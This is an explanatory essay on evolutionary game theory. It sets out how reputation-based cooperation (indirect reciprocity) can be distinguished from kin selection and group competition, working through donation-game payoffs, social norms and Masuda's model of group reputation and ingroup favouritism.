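# Telling reputation-based cooperation apart from group competition and kin selection

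## The game, the rival explanations and what each has to explain

Indirect reciprocity is cooperation based on reputation. People help those known for helping others, so someone who gives something up to help one person is later helped by another. Biologists and economists use it to explain why humans help strangers they will never meet again. The rival explanations are kin selection, in which relatives may help one another because they share genes, and group competition, in which groups with many helpful members may outlast or outgrow groups with few. Where people live in villages, clans or congregations, all three can operate at once and produce much the same pattern, in which people treat their own group better than outsiders.

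*Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity* (2012) models groups whose members share reputations with one another but not with other groups. Favouritism towards the ingroup emerges even though players have no preference for insiders and act only on the reputations available to them. An observer who saw only the behaviour could easily attribute it to kinship or to rivalry between groups.

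### The donation game

Theorists reduce the problem to the donation game. A donor can give a recipient a benefit b at a smaller personal cost c. If the donor declines, neither player gains or loses anything. Payoffs represent reproductive success or, where behaviour spreads by imitation, whatever makes a person worth copying. Suppose b = 5 and c = 1, and everyone acts once as donor and once as recipient, with partners drawn at random from a large population. Each player ends with 5 − 1 = 4 if everybody helps and 0 if nobody does.

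Now suppose that 60 per cent of the players always help and the rest, the defectors, never do. Helpers and defectors alike have a 0.6 chance of meeting a donor who gives, so each receives 3 on average. A helper also loses 1 by helping, which leaves 2, while a defector keeps all 3. For any share x of helpers, a helper's payoff is 5x − 1 and a defector's is 5x, so a helper always gets 1 less. If the type with the higher payoff leaves more offspring or attracts more imitators, defectors multiply until no helpers remain. The average payoff, 4x, falls as helpers disappear, from 4 when everyone helps to 0 when no one does.

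All of this follows because helpers and defectors receive the same amount of help. One kind of explanation for cooperation gives a reason why more help goes to helpers. Theorists call any such tendency assortment, whatever its cause. In another kind, defectors keep their advantage within each group, but something that happens between groups offsets it.

### What each mechanism depends on

Reputation breaks the equality through a record of past conduct. A farmer lends her plough to a neighbour. A third farmer hears of it and lends her his ox the next spring, but he turns away a man who has always refused to lend. The third farmer is a discriminator, a player who helps recipients in good standing and refuses those in bad standing. He relies on a social norm, the rule by which observers turn an action into a good or bad reputation. The norm matters because a farmer who refuses to lend to a miser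 has outwardly done the same thing as the miser, and people need a way to judge the two refusals differently.

Kin selection can favour help without any record of the recipient's past behaviour, because relatives tend to share the helper's inherited type. Relatedness, r, measures how much more likely than chance a partner is to carry that type, and is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that selection favours costly help when br > c. With a benefit b of 5 and a cost c of 1, it favours helping a full sibling (br = 2.5) but not a first cousin (br = 0.625). *Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007) describes two common ways in which help reaches relatives. Individuals may recognise their kin, or they may simply stay near where they were born, so that even indiscriminate help to neighbours goes mostly to kin.

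West and colleagues also clearly separate these two mechanisms by distinguishing direct benefits, which increase the helper's own lifetime reproduction, from indirect benefits, which increase the reproduction of others who carry the same genes. They class the benefit of reputation-based help as direct. Lending the plough leaves the lender worse off on the day but better off over a lifetime, so by their definition it is not altruism.

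Group competition can spread helping because groups with more helpers do better than other groups. Suppose one village has 80 per cent helpers and another has 20 per cent, and the members of each play the donation game only among themselves. In the first village a helper earns 3 and a defector 4; in the second a helper earns 0 and a defector 1. Defectors earn more than helpers in both villages, but the average payoff is 3.2 in the first and 0.8 in the second. If the first village takes its neighbour's land, founds colonies faster or has its customs copied, helpers can become more common overall even as their share falls inside every village. Whether they do depends on how often villages compete in these ways compared with how fast defectors spread within them.

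The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed a process of this kind in 1962. He thought animals restrain their breeding because groups that breed without restraint exhaust their food and die out. West and colleagues discuss a later model in which human groups compete two at a time for territory, and the group with more cooperators wins. They point out that one extra cooperator may decide the contest and so gain directly from the victory, which means that cooperation favored by group competition is not necessarily self-sacrifice.

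Assortative reproduction can give helpers an advantage through where their offspring settle, without any contest between villages. Suppose that the villages never fight, displace one another or copy one another's customs, but that the children of helpers tend to settle among helpers, perhaps only because they stay near their parents. Let half the population be helpers and let r be 0.3. A helper's partner is then a helper with probability 0.65, and a defector's partner is a helper with probability 0.35. The helper earns 5 × 0.65 − 1 = 2.25 and the defector earns 5 × 0.35 = 1.75. The difference, 0.5, is exactly br − c, which is why many theorists regard assortative reproduction as kin selection under another description.

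Writers have used "group selection" for both of these last two processes. Masuda (2012), in *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation*, separates group competition from assortative reproduction to argue that his own reputation-based mechanism is neither. West and colleagues make much the same distinction between an "old" group selection, in which whole groups survive or go extinct, and a "new" one from the 1970s, in which individuals interact in small groups and then contribute offspring to a common pool. They complain that authors switch between the two, so that the soundness of the new theory seems to support the old. The biologists Wilson and Wilson, who are far more sympathetic to group selection, also found the literature inconsistent, with some authors writing as if nothing had changed since the 1960s and others as if the theory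 had fully recovered.

Researchers also disagree about whether kin selection and group selection are fundamentally distinct. *Price's equation made clear* (2020) treats them as two ways of describing one process, while van Veelen (2020), in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, denies that all group selection is kin selection. The dispute matters less for diagnosis than it may seem, because whether groups displace one another and where the young settle are separate facts about a population, and a modeller can change either without changing the other.

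### Rules that look alike

Masuda fits his result into a scheme that the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak published in 2006, in which each mechanism supports cooperation only if the ratio b/c exceeds a threshold. The five mechanisms are kin selection, direct reciprocity (the same two people meet repeatedly and repay each other), indirect reciprocity, network reciprocity (helpers form clusters among their neighbours) and group selection. Three of the five thresholds have the same form.

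| Mechanism | Rule | What the middle term measures | Needed at b = 5, c = 1 | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect reciprocity | bq > c | Chance that a donor knows the recipient's reputation | q above 0.2 | More gossip, better records |
| Kin selection | br > c | How much more likely than chance a partner is to carry the actor's inherited type | r above 0.2 | Offspring that stay near home, recognition of kin |
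| Direct reciprocity | bw > c | Chance that the same two players meet again | w above 0.2 | Longer acquaintance |

Because the thresholds match, a model fitted to data may show that cooperation appears once some quantity passes c/b, but this is little evidence that the quantity is relatedness. A probability of hearing gossip would behave the same way. Masuda's model adds another such quantity in the condition br_in > c, where r_in is the probability that donor and recipient belong to the same group. He remarks that r_in corresponds to r in kin selection, but the two share only their place in the formula, since a town of unrelated strangers can have an r_in of 0.9.

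Nowak's rule for group selection requires b/c to exceed a threshold that rises with group size and falls with the number of groups, so cooperation does best with many small groups. The rule describes group competition because it comes from a model in which successful groups grow and split while others vanish.

The rules for kinship and reputation also differ when cooperators are rare. Under the kinship rule, br > c, helpers in the simple model outearn defectors however few or many there are. Under the reputation rule, bq > c, discriminators can resist defectors once discriminators are common, but the rule doesn't guarantee that they do better than defectors when they are rare.

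### Three questions

A claim that a mechanism "explains" cooperation may mean that it keeps cooperation stable once most people cooperate, that it gets cooperation started, or that it determines which of several cooperative norms prevails.

Take stability, with q = 0.6. In a population of discriminators everyone earns 4. A lone defector gets help only from donors who do not know his record, which is worth 5 × 0.4 = 2, so defecting does not pay. Reputation accounts for the stability by itself. (The sum assumes a norm under which refusing a known defector does no harm to one's own standing.)

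With the same numbers, discriminators cannot spread when they are rare. A lone discriminator among defectors gives to the 40 per cent whose records she does not know and gets nothing back, so she earns −0.4 while the defectors earn 0. Discriminators do better than defectors only when they make up more than one sixth of the population. Masuda found, in his model with groups, that universal defection is stable under every social norm he examined, so a better norm does not remove the difficulty.

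Something else has to get discriminators past the threshold while they are rare. It may be luck in a small population, where genetic drift (random change in the frequency of types) can make a rare type common, or it may be kinship. If relatedness is r, a rare discriminator still meets another discriminator with probability r, and earns 4r − 0.4(1 − r) on average, which is positive when r exceeds 1/11. First cousins (r = 1/8) are related closely enough for this, but too distantly to sustain unconditional help at these payoffs, as the earlier calculation showed. So kinship could explain how the practice started, and reputation could explain why it continued after the cousins had dispersed and r had fallen to zero.

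The choice among norms also needs explaining. In Masuda's model, some norms support helping everyone and others support ingroup favouritism, which means helping members of one's own group and refusing outsiders. If donor and recipient share a group half the time, universal helpers earn 4 a round and strict ingroup favourers earn 4 × 0.5 = 2. Both arrangements are stable, since br_in is 2.5 and exceeds c. A single member of the poorer population who began helping outsiders would lose c each time and get nothing in return. Comparing the payoffs of individual deviants therefore cannot show which arrangement a population ends up with. Masuda acknowledges that, because he compared payoffs without modelling reproduction, his analysis does not explain how cooperation emerges or how likely the various outcomes are.

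Group competition may explain which reputation norm spreads. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, model tribes that each follow a single reputation norm, with selection acting on both the tribes and their members. The stern-judging norm, which condemns both helping the bad and refusing to help the good, prevailed. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, uses the term "equilibrium selection" for competition among groups whose arrangements are already stable. Under equilibrium selection, reputation or punishment sustains cooperation, and group competition decides only which version of it spreads. Smith distinguishes this from models in which a costly institution lasts only while groups compete, so that cooperation depends entirely on that competition.

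### Three interventions

Each causal step can be removed, at least in a model. The test for reputation is to hide the records, either by setting q to zero in the model or by not showing donors in an experiment what recipients have done. Discriminators then help everybody, a lone defector earns 5 against their 4, and cooperation that depended on reputation breaks down. Siblings still help each other, as long as hiding the records doesn't also hide who their siblings are.

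A test for group competition prevents any group from displacing another, outgrowing it or copying its customs, while individuals go on reproducing and imitating within their groups as before. If cooperation then decays, competition was sustaining it, but if cooperation persists, competition may still have determined which norm was established.

Assigning each newborn to a random group, whatever its type, tests for kinship and assortative reproduction. In a large population, this reduces relatedness within groups to zero, and unconditional helpers lose their advantage. When strategies spread by imitation, the equivalent test lets each player copy anyone in the population instead of a neighbour.

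The effect of an intervention also depends on the population it starts from. In the example of the cousins, shuffling the offspring once discriminators are common changes nothing, but shuffling them while discriminators are rare prevents cooperation from starting. An investigator who tested only a population of established cooperators would report that kinship played no part, and so miss its role in starting the cooperation.

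## Testing whether reputation alone makes cooperation pay

An investigator can test whether reputation would be enough to sustain cooperation without kinship or group competition by calculating payoffs in a very large population whose members meet at random. Partners are no more alike than chance would make them and no groups compete, so if helping pays, it pays because of reputation. This static analysis compares payoffs but does not model how strategies spread.

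### Residents and deviants

*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) sets out the general test. All residents follow one social norm, which consists of an action rule for donors and an assessment rule for observers. The first step is to calculate the share of residents with a good reputation after many rounds, when as many people regain a good reputation as lose one. This share determines the residents' payoff. The second step is to introduce a single deviant with a different action rule. His behavior leads to a long-run reputation, which determines how often residents help him and so what he earns. The norm passes if every such deviant earns strictly less than a resident.

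The donor and the recipient can each be in good or bad standing, which makes four situations. A rule that prescribes helping or refusing in each situation can take 2⁴ = 16 forms, so there are 15 deviant rules to test against each resident rule. Glynatsi and colleagues leave out deviants who judge others differently, because one dissenting opinion cannot change a reputation that everyone else agrees on.

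In the simplest case nobody makes mistakes, and the residents are discriminators who help anyone whose record they cannot see, as in the earlier example with q = 0.6. A resident earns b − c = 4, and a lone defector earns b(1 − q). At q = 0.3 the defector earns 3.5, less than a resident. At q = 0.1 the defector earns 4.5, and defection spreads if higher payoffs attract imitators. Residents do better when b − c > b(1 − q), which simplifies to bq > c, the rule Nowak gave in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006). In this example the threshold is q = 0.2.

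The threshold also applies to each single act. Refusing saves the donor 1 and costs him 5 if the next donor knows about it, so the expected loss is 1.5 at q = 0.3 and 0.5 at q = 0.1. The same threshold therefore applies to a donor who refuses only people whose records he cannot see. At q = 0.3 he earns 3.65, provided that observers hold such refusals against him. Kim and Murase (2025) show in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* that this condition is essential. Under any stable norm with full cooperation in their model, donors help people of unknown reputation and gain a good reputation by doing so.

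### Hiding the records

In the earlier calculation, a lone defector does better than the residents once q falls to zero. Cooperation that continues when records are hidden must therefore depend on something other than reputation, such as kinship, group competition or repeated dealings between the same two people.

The result depends on which information the investigator hides. Kim and Murase compare two similar cases. In one, donors often cannot see the recipient's record, and the condition is bq > c, as above. In the other, observers miss many acts, but a person's last recorded reputation stays visible until somebody sees the next act. These missed acts don't affect whether cooperation is stable. If observers see one act in ten, a refusal is ten times less likely to earn a bad reputation, but the bad reputation lasts ten times as long, so the expected loss is still 5. An experimenter who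 concealed nine acts in ten but left the old ratings on display would see cooperation continue, and might wrongly conclude that reputation had nothing to do with it.

The two effects cancel only if donors cannot tell when somebody is watching. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* (Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, 2015) studies "hypocritical" players, who help in public and defect in private. If half of all acts are public and always seen, and observers see 10 per cent of the private ones, a hypocrite bears half the cost of helping and is in good standing 91 per cent of the time. He earns 4.05, which is more than the residents earn. If observers see 20 per cent of private acts, he earns 3.67, which is less. The hypocrite therefore belongs on the list of deviants wherever people can tell whether they are being watched.

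Hiding the records can show that cooperation needs reputation, but not that reputation is enough. Suppose q is 0.15 and relatedness r is 0.1, both below the threshold of 0.2. One in ten of a rare defector's partners is then a fellow defector, and the others help him 85 per cent of the time, so he earns 0.9 × 5 × 0.85 = 3.83. Residents earn 4, so cooperation is stable. Hiding the records raises the defector's payoff to 4.5, and scattering the relatives instead raises it to 4.25. Either change destroys cooperation, so an investigator who only hid the records would wrongly conclude that reputation alone sustains it. The static test avoids this mistake because it sets r to zero from the start.

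### Four norms

So far, refusing to help a known defector has not hurt the refuser's reputation. Observers may judge the refusal badly, however, and the best-known norms differ only in how they judge a donor whose recipient is in bad standing. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) describes four of these norms. Its terms "simple standing" and "stern judging" are shortened here to "standing" and "judging".

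| Norm | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

Scoring needs the least information, since observers only have to notice whether the donor helped. But it gives a discriminator who refuses to help a miser the same bad name as the miser. Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein, who also ran simulations, argued in 2001 that a player under scoring does better to ignore the recipient's reputation and consider only his own. If a good name brings him more than he loses by helping, it does so whoever the recipient is.

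The conditions that Glynatsi and colleagues derive make the argument exact. For norms like these four, which take no account of the donor's previous standing, a good name is worth exactly one benefit, b, because it lasts on average for one turn as recipient. Discriminating is the best policy only if two inequalities hold:

- with a good recipient, (chance of a good name after helping − chance after refusing) × b > c
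- with a bad recipient, (chance of a good name after helping − chance after refusing) × b < c

Under scoring the two brackets are identical. Without errors both equal 1, so 5 would have to be both larger and smaller than 1. Observers could overlook 80 per cent of refusals, so that a refuser loses 0.2 × 5 = 1 on average, exactly what refusing saves. But then every deviant earns the same as a resident, so other strategies can spread by drift.

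Mistakes make matters worse. Suppose that donors can see every record (q = 1) and that in 2 per cent of cases the public verdict on a donor is the opposite of what the norm requires. The test then gives these results:

| Norm | Residents in good standing | Resident discriminator earns | Lone defector earns | Lone unconditional helper earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 50% | 2.00 | 0.10 | 3.90 |
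| Standing | 98% | 3.92 | 0.20 | 3.90 |
| Judging | 98% | 3.92 | 0.20 | 3.80 |
| Shunning | 50% | 2.00 | 0.10 | 1.50 |

Under scoring, helping gives a donor good standing and refusing gives them bad standing. Discriminators help only recipients in good standing, so they take on the standing of whoever they meet. Errors are never corrected, and they accumulate until half the population is in bad standing. If donors also accidentally fail to help 2 per cent of the time, only about a third of the population stays in good standing.

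A lone defector does very badly in this population, so testing only defectors would make the norm look stable. But an unconditional helper earns nearly twice as much as the resident discriminators. Once unconditional helpers have replaced the discriminators, nobody refuses to help defectors, and defection becomes advantageous again. Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A tale of two defectors*, likewise found that when errors occur, scoring could not sustain cooperation but standing could.

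Standing and judging repair scoring by excusing justified refusal. A donor who refuses someone in bad standing stays in good standing, so a mistake harms one person for a short time and goes no further. The repair has a price in information, because observers now need to know about the recipient as well as the act. The two norms tolerate errors equally well. Glynatsi and colleagues show that both are stable if

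b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2μ)(1 − μₑ)(1 − ε)],

where μ is the rate of wrong verdicts, μₑ the rate at which donors fail to help by accident, and ε the rate at which observers mistake a refusal for help. With all three at 10 per cent, b/c has to exceed only 1.54. But judging penalises deviants more heavily, since observers condemn help to the bad. In the table an unconditional helper loses 0.12 under judging and 0.02 under standing. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that this may be why judging does better in simulations of competing norms.

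Shunning also passes the test, since no deviant does better than a resident. But residents help only half the time and earn 2, because a donor gets a bad reputation just for meeting someone who has one. A norm can be stable without producing much cooperation, so the long-run share of residents in good standing matters as much as whether deviants do better.

### The leading eight

Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched a much larger set of norms, in which observers may also consider the donor's previous standing. An observer's judgment can then depend on eight combinations of act, donor's standing and recipient's standing. This gives 2⁸ = 256 possible assessment rules, and donors could pair each one with any of the 16 action rules. They report in *The leading eight* (2006) that only eight assessment rules keep a high level of cooperation stable when people sometimes fail to help and sometimes misreport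 what they saw.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, list the rules that the eight norms share. Good donors keep their good reputation when they help good recipients or refuse bad ones. Any donor who refuses a good recipient gets a bad reputation, and a bad donor regains a good reputation by helping a good recipient. These rules leave open three judgments, all about donors who face a bad recipient, and the 2³ ways of filling them in produce the eight norms. Standing and judging are the only two of the eight that ignore the donor's previous reputation. Scoring and shunning both fail because they give good donors a bad reputation for refusing bad recipients.

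The leading eight norms are stable when errors are rare and the benefit of cooperation, b, exceeds its cost, c. Glynatsi and colleagues add sixteen norms that need b > 2c. Under these, a donor in bad standing can refuse to help a good recipient and still regain good standing. With b = 5 and c = 1, all twenty-four are stable. So a norm outside the leading eight is not evidence against reputation as the explanation. The test has to use the norm people follow and the benefits and costs they face.

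### When observers disagree

All these results assume public assessment, in which everyone holds the same opinion of everyone else. Under private assessment, each observer has his own opinions and makes his own mistakes. A farmer may refuse to lend to a man she considers a miser while a neighbour who thinks well of the man watches. The neighbour thinks she has refused a good man, so he thinks worse of her and may later refuse her in front of somebody else.

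*The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity* (Perret, Krellner and Han, 2021) examines every possible moral rule in a private-assessment model. It finds many stable rules when nobody makes errors, but none when people do. Murase and Hilbe reach a less pessimistic conclusion, that stability depends on how closely opinions agree. If opinions are statistically independent, no cooperative norm is stable. A donor's opinion of a recipient then doesn't help her predict what others think of him, so she gains nothing by acting on it. She does best to help everyone if a good reputation is worth the sacrifice, and otherwise to help nobody.

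Suppose instead that everyone watches every act but each person errs separately. Murase and Hilbe confirm an earlier result of Fujimoto and Ohtsuki that, when errors are rare, standing is stable only if b/c lies between about 1 and 2. A larger benefit makes standing unstable because donors risk losing more when they refuse to help someone by mistake. When a donor thinks a recipient is bad, others agree about half the time, and the donor is mistaken the other half, so refusing has roughly an even chance of losing the donor b. With b = 5, the expected loss is 2.5, while helping costs 1, so donors do better by helping even people they believe to be bad. Unconditional helpers therefore do better than discriminators, and defectors can then spread. Under judging, disagreements multiply until opinions are no better than coin tosses, and no benefit is large enough to make the norm stable.

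Gossip can reduce disagreement about reputations. According to Murase and Hilbe's formula for judging, at b/c = 5 and a 2 per cent error rate, stability requires gossip to remove only about 11 per cent of the disagreement that independent observers would have. Donors then help only about 56 per cent of the time, compared with about 94 per cent if gossip removes 63 per cent of the disagreement. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, propose a different remedy, in which people give one another graded scores instead of one of two labels and help anyone above a cut-off.

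Kim and Murase's finding that missed acts are harmless also fails under private assessment. As they point out, people who see fewer acts in common agree less, and cooperation becomes less stable. An investigator therefore needs to establish whether opinions are shared before running the test. In a model with public records, reputation may sustain cooperation that it could not sustain among people who form their opinions privately. Murase and Hilbe suggest that indirect reciprocity might still evolve in such a case with another mechanism, such as group structure.

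### Starting from a few cooperators

A population of defectors also passes the test, as it did in Masuda's model. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, extend the test to groups of three or more who contribute to a common pool, and there too universal defection is stable under every norm. They also find that under some of their most robust norms, reputations can settle in either of two long-run states, one with most people in good standing and one with almost everyone in bad standing, depending on where the population starts. One calculation of the long-run share is therefore not enough for the first step of the procedure.

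Testing against a single deviant also does not cover every threat. Several strategies may persist together, and Murase and Hilbe note that in earlier models discriminators who follow the standing norm coexist with unconditional helpers. It is unknown whether such mixtures could withstand a wider range of deviants.

How far a population must already have come before reputation takes over depends on q. Suppose a share x of the population are discriminators who excuse one another's justified refusals, and the rest are defectors. Discriminators earn more when

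x > c(1 − q) / [q(b − c)].

At q = 0.6, this gives the one-sixth found earlier. The share of discriminators needed is less than 3 per cent of the population at q = 0.9 but more than 58 per cent at q = 0.3, even though cooperation at q = 0.3 passes the static test by half a unit of payoff.

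## Running the same test when reputations attach to groups

People usually know their neighbours as individuals and strangers mainly by where they come from. Social psychologists use the term outgroup homogeneity for the tendency to see members of another group as alike. Masuda added this tendency to a static analysis of the donation game to find out whether reputation alone could sustain help between groups, and whether it could also sustain help given only within a group.

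### Insiders one by one, outsiders by group

Masuda's model has infinitely many groups, each infinitely large. A donor meets a recipient from his own group with probability r_in and from another group otherwise. Because the groups are infinite, no single person can change his group's reputation, and no pair meets twice, so nobody can repay a favour directly.

Suppose the groups are villages. Members of a village know each other's personal reputations, good or bad. They know every other village by a single reputation, also good or bad, and apply it to anyone from there. When a villager helps or refuses a fellow villager, his village judges him. When he helps or refuses someone from another village, his own village revises his personal reputation and outsiders revise his village's reputation. Each of these judgments can follow its own rule, which Masuda calls a subnorm.

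| Subnorm | Who judges | The act | What the verdict changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home norm | Donor's own group | Helping or refusing a fellow member | Donor's personal reputation |
| Away norm | Donor's own group | Helping or refusing an outsider | Donor's personal reputation |
| Outsiders' norm | Other groups | Helping or refusing an outsider | Reputation of the donor's whole group |

Villagers may therefore condemn a man who refuses to help a neighbour in good standing but approve when he refuses to help a stranger from a respected village.

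Each subnorm labels a donor good or bad in four situations (help or refusal, towards a good or a bad recipient), so it can take 16 forms, and the three subnorms together make 16³ = 4,096 social norms. Donors can help everyone, nobody, only the good or only the bad, and can choose differently for insiders and outsiders, which makes 16 action rules. Masuda examined all 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 pairs of action rule and norm. Observers in the model occasionally assign the wrong label. Without such errors, everyone might have a good reputation, and a discriminator would then earn the same as someone who helps everyone.

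### What a lone deviant can gain

Besides universal defection, Masuda found 588 pairs that earn a positive payoff and that no single deviant can upset. All 588 require br_in > c.

The condition is easiest to derive for full cooperation, where everyone helps both insiders and outsiders and earns b − c = 4. A lone defector soon gets a bad reputation in his own village, and his neighbours stop helping him. Strangers know only that he comes from a good village, so they keep helping him. Strangers are the potential donors in a fraction 1 − r_in of his turns as recipient, so he earns b(1 − r_in). Residents do better when b − c > b(1 − r_in), which simplifies to br_in > c.

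At r_in = 0.3, a defector earns 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 and cooperation is stable. At r_in = 0.1, he earns 5 × 0.9 = 4.5, which is more than the residents earn, so cooperation is not stable. A defector in the undivided population earned the same payoffs at q = 0.3 and q = 0.1. A deviant who helps his neighbours but refuses all strangers earns 3.65 at r_in = 0.3, which also matches the earlier figure for a donor who refused only people whose records he could not see.

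The figures agree because r_in has replaced q as the probability that the donor knows the recipient's own record, whether or not the two are kin. A donor who refuses saves 1 but loses his good name for an average of one turn as recipient. The donor he then meets is a fellow villager with probability r_in, so he loses 5r_in on average. This holds whether he refused a neighbour or a stranger, provided that his village condemns both.

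Group reputation therefore does not allow cooperation in larger populations, as Masuda points out. Suppose people can keep track of 150 others and meet partners at random. With b = 5 and c = 1, q falls below c/b = 0.2 once the population exceeds 750, and dividing people into villages of 150 gives r_in the same value as q. Group reputation extends help to strangers in a population that already meets the condition, but it doesn't give anyone a new reason to help.

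*When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* (Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues, 2024) provides an independent check. In its model, discriminators consult the reputation of the recipient's whole group with probability p, for insiders and outsiders alike, and otherwise consult the recipient's own record. People copy strategies with higher payoffs from anyone in the population, and no group replaces another. Here 1 − p corresponds to r_in, so with b = 3, c = 1 and no errors, cooperation should fail once p passes two thirds. The paper reports that with 2 per cent errors and the judging norm, cooperation was already unstable at p = 0.67, leaving universal defection as the only stable outcome. It gives the same explanation, that a person gains little by helping if donors look only at the group's name.

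### When a whole group deviates

Testing lone deviants cannot show whether a whole village could exploit its good name. Suppose everyone helps everyone, and villagers think badly of a neighbour who refuses a stranger, but outsiders count every act as good. Now suppose the members of one village always help each other but refuse all strangers. At r_in = 0.3 they earn 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.7, while everyone else earns 4. If outsiders also thought badly of villagers who refuse strangers, the village would lose its good name and its members would earn only 0.3 × 4 = 1.2.

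Masuda calls such a village a group mutant, a whole group that differs from the residents in behaviour or norm. There are 65,535 conceivable kinds, but a single deviant could take over many of them from within. He therefore tested the 588 pairs against two narrower sets.

In Masuda's first scenario, the mutant group keeps the residents' norm and differs only in how it behaves. He considers only behaviour that could have spread from a single deviant if br_in were below c. Of the 588 pairs, 440 withstand every such group, and 270 of those have perfect cooperation inside groups. In the other 170, people help insiders only part of the time.

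In the second scenario, a group arrives from another population and brings its own norm, as when two cultures meet. Its home population must be stable against lone deviants, a condition that populations of pure defectors also meet. None of the 588 pairs earns strictly more than every such group, but 140, all of them among the 270, earn at least as much.

Ties are unavoidable here because some norms lead to identical behaviour. The standing and judging norms differ only over a donor who helps a bad recipient, and discriminators never do that, so a village that switched its home norm from one to the other would act and earn the same. Masuda therefore added the usual second requirement for ties, which is that if a mutant group earns the same as the residents, the residents must earn more than the mutants in a population that the mutants have taken over. Each of the 140 pairs meets this requirement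 against every mutant except those that differ from it only in the home and away norms. Masuda infers that different groups could use different versions of these norms side by side.

When shunning is the home norm, it passes the first scenario but fails the second, because mistakes take longer to clear up under shunning, so an immigrant village that uses standing earns slightly more.

### Full cooperation and favouritism

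The stable pairs with perfect cooperation inside groups fall into three kinds, which differ in how people treat outsiders.

| Outcome | Help for outsiders | Payoff | Payoff at r_in = 0.3 | Pairs, first scenario | Pairs, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | Always | b − c | 4.0 | 18 | 8 |
| Partial favouritism | Half the time | (b − c)(1 + r_in)/2 | 2.6 | 12 | 4 |
| Perfect favouritism | Never | (b − c)r_in | 1.2 | 240 | 128 |

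Full cooperation requires outsiders to use standing or judging. The away norm must also be serious (standing, judging or shunning), since a donor helps strangers because of what his own neighbours will think of him. Refusing to help a stranger does the neighbours no direct harm, but it would damage the village's reputation if others did the same.

Partial favouritism arises when outsiders use scoring or shunning instead. Donors still help strangers from good villages and refuse strangers from bad ones. But mistakes spread from village to village, as they did between individuals under these two norms, until half of the villages have bad reputations. Personal reputations don't suffer, because the away norm is standing or judging, and neighbours excuse a donor who refuses someone from a bad village. Three of the twelve pairs in the first scenario also need r_in above about 0.41 or 0.5. Otherwise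 a group that neglected its own members and helped outsiders could earn more than the residents.

Under perfect favouritism donors refuse every outsider, whatever the reputation of the outsider's village. This does not hurt their standing with their neighbours, but refusing a fellow villager in good standing would. The stability condition is again br_in > c, for a slightly different reason. A lone defector loses his good standing each time he refuses a neighbour but regains it each time he refuses a stranger, since everyone else refuses strangers too. At r_in = 0.3 he is therefore in good standing 70 per cent of the time and earns 5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 1.05, less than the residents' 1.2. At r_in = 0.1 he earns 0.45, more than the residents' 0.4.

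The high count for perfect favouritism is weak evidence of how common it should be. If donors refuse all outsiders, the outsiders' norm doesn't affect what anyone does, so all 16 of its forms are compatible with favouritism. Most of the 240 pairs are variations of this kind.

He also asked what happens if people cannot keep three rules apart and villagers apply the home norm to outsiders as well. Every home norm in the table's pairs is serious, so it condemns refusing a recipient in good standing. A donor who refuses all strangers then loses his own good standing whenever the stranger's village is in good standing, and he would do better to help in those cases. Even if nearly all villages were in bad standing, an occasional mistake would put one of them in good standing, and a donor who helped its members would do slightly better than one who refused all strangers. Perfect favouritism is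 therefore unstable. Partial favouritism survives as long as outsiders use a cruder rule than insiders do. If outsiders must use the same rule too, only full cooperation remains, and the rule must be standing or judging.

That result applies only to populations in which insiders always help one another. Shunning in all three positions also passes the first scenario if r_in is below 0.5, but people then help only half the time, treating insiders and outsiders alike. A single standard doesn't produce favouritism in either case. Masuda reached the same conclusion in a variant of the model where outsiders also judge what villagers do among themselves.

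Under any one norm, at most one action rule with a positive payoff is stable, so full cooperation and favouritism are never both stable. Urging people to help outsiders will therefore fail unless the norm changes. If two populations share all three subnorms but only one helps outsiders, reputation as Masuda models it cannot account for the difference.

However, the check depends on how people use general impressions. *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a population without groups, where deviants sometimes act on the residents' overall reputation instead of the recipient's own. One norm can then support several cooperative action rules. With b = 1.5 and c = 1, the number of stable cooperative pairs rises from 25 to 60 as deviants come to rely entirely on the general impression.

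### Whether comparing groups brings in group selection

Masuda's model has no group competition, because no group replaces another, and no assortative reproduction, because nobody reproduces. It does compare one group's earnings with those of the rest, which looks a good deal like group competition, but Masuda says he uses group mutants only to narrow down arrangements that are already stable against individual mutants.

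We can check this reply by dropping the group test. All 588 pairs then remain, including every case of full cooperation and favouritism in the table. The condition br_in > c also still holds, because it was derived by considering only lone deviants. The group test can only remove pairs, so it cannot be what makes cooperation stable in any of them.

Of the 140 pairs that pass the second scenario, 128 are perfect favouritism, which has the lowest payoff of the three outcomes. If the test were a contest between groups, one would expect the most productive arrangements to survive. Favouritism survives because the test places one deviant village among residents who do not change. A village of universal helpers surrounded by favourers gains 4 from each exchange at home and loses 1 on each exchange with a stranger, so at r_in = 0.3 it earns 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5, while the favourers earn 1.2.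 A world made up entirely of universal helpers would earn 4, but the test does not compare whole worlds.

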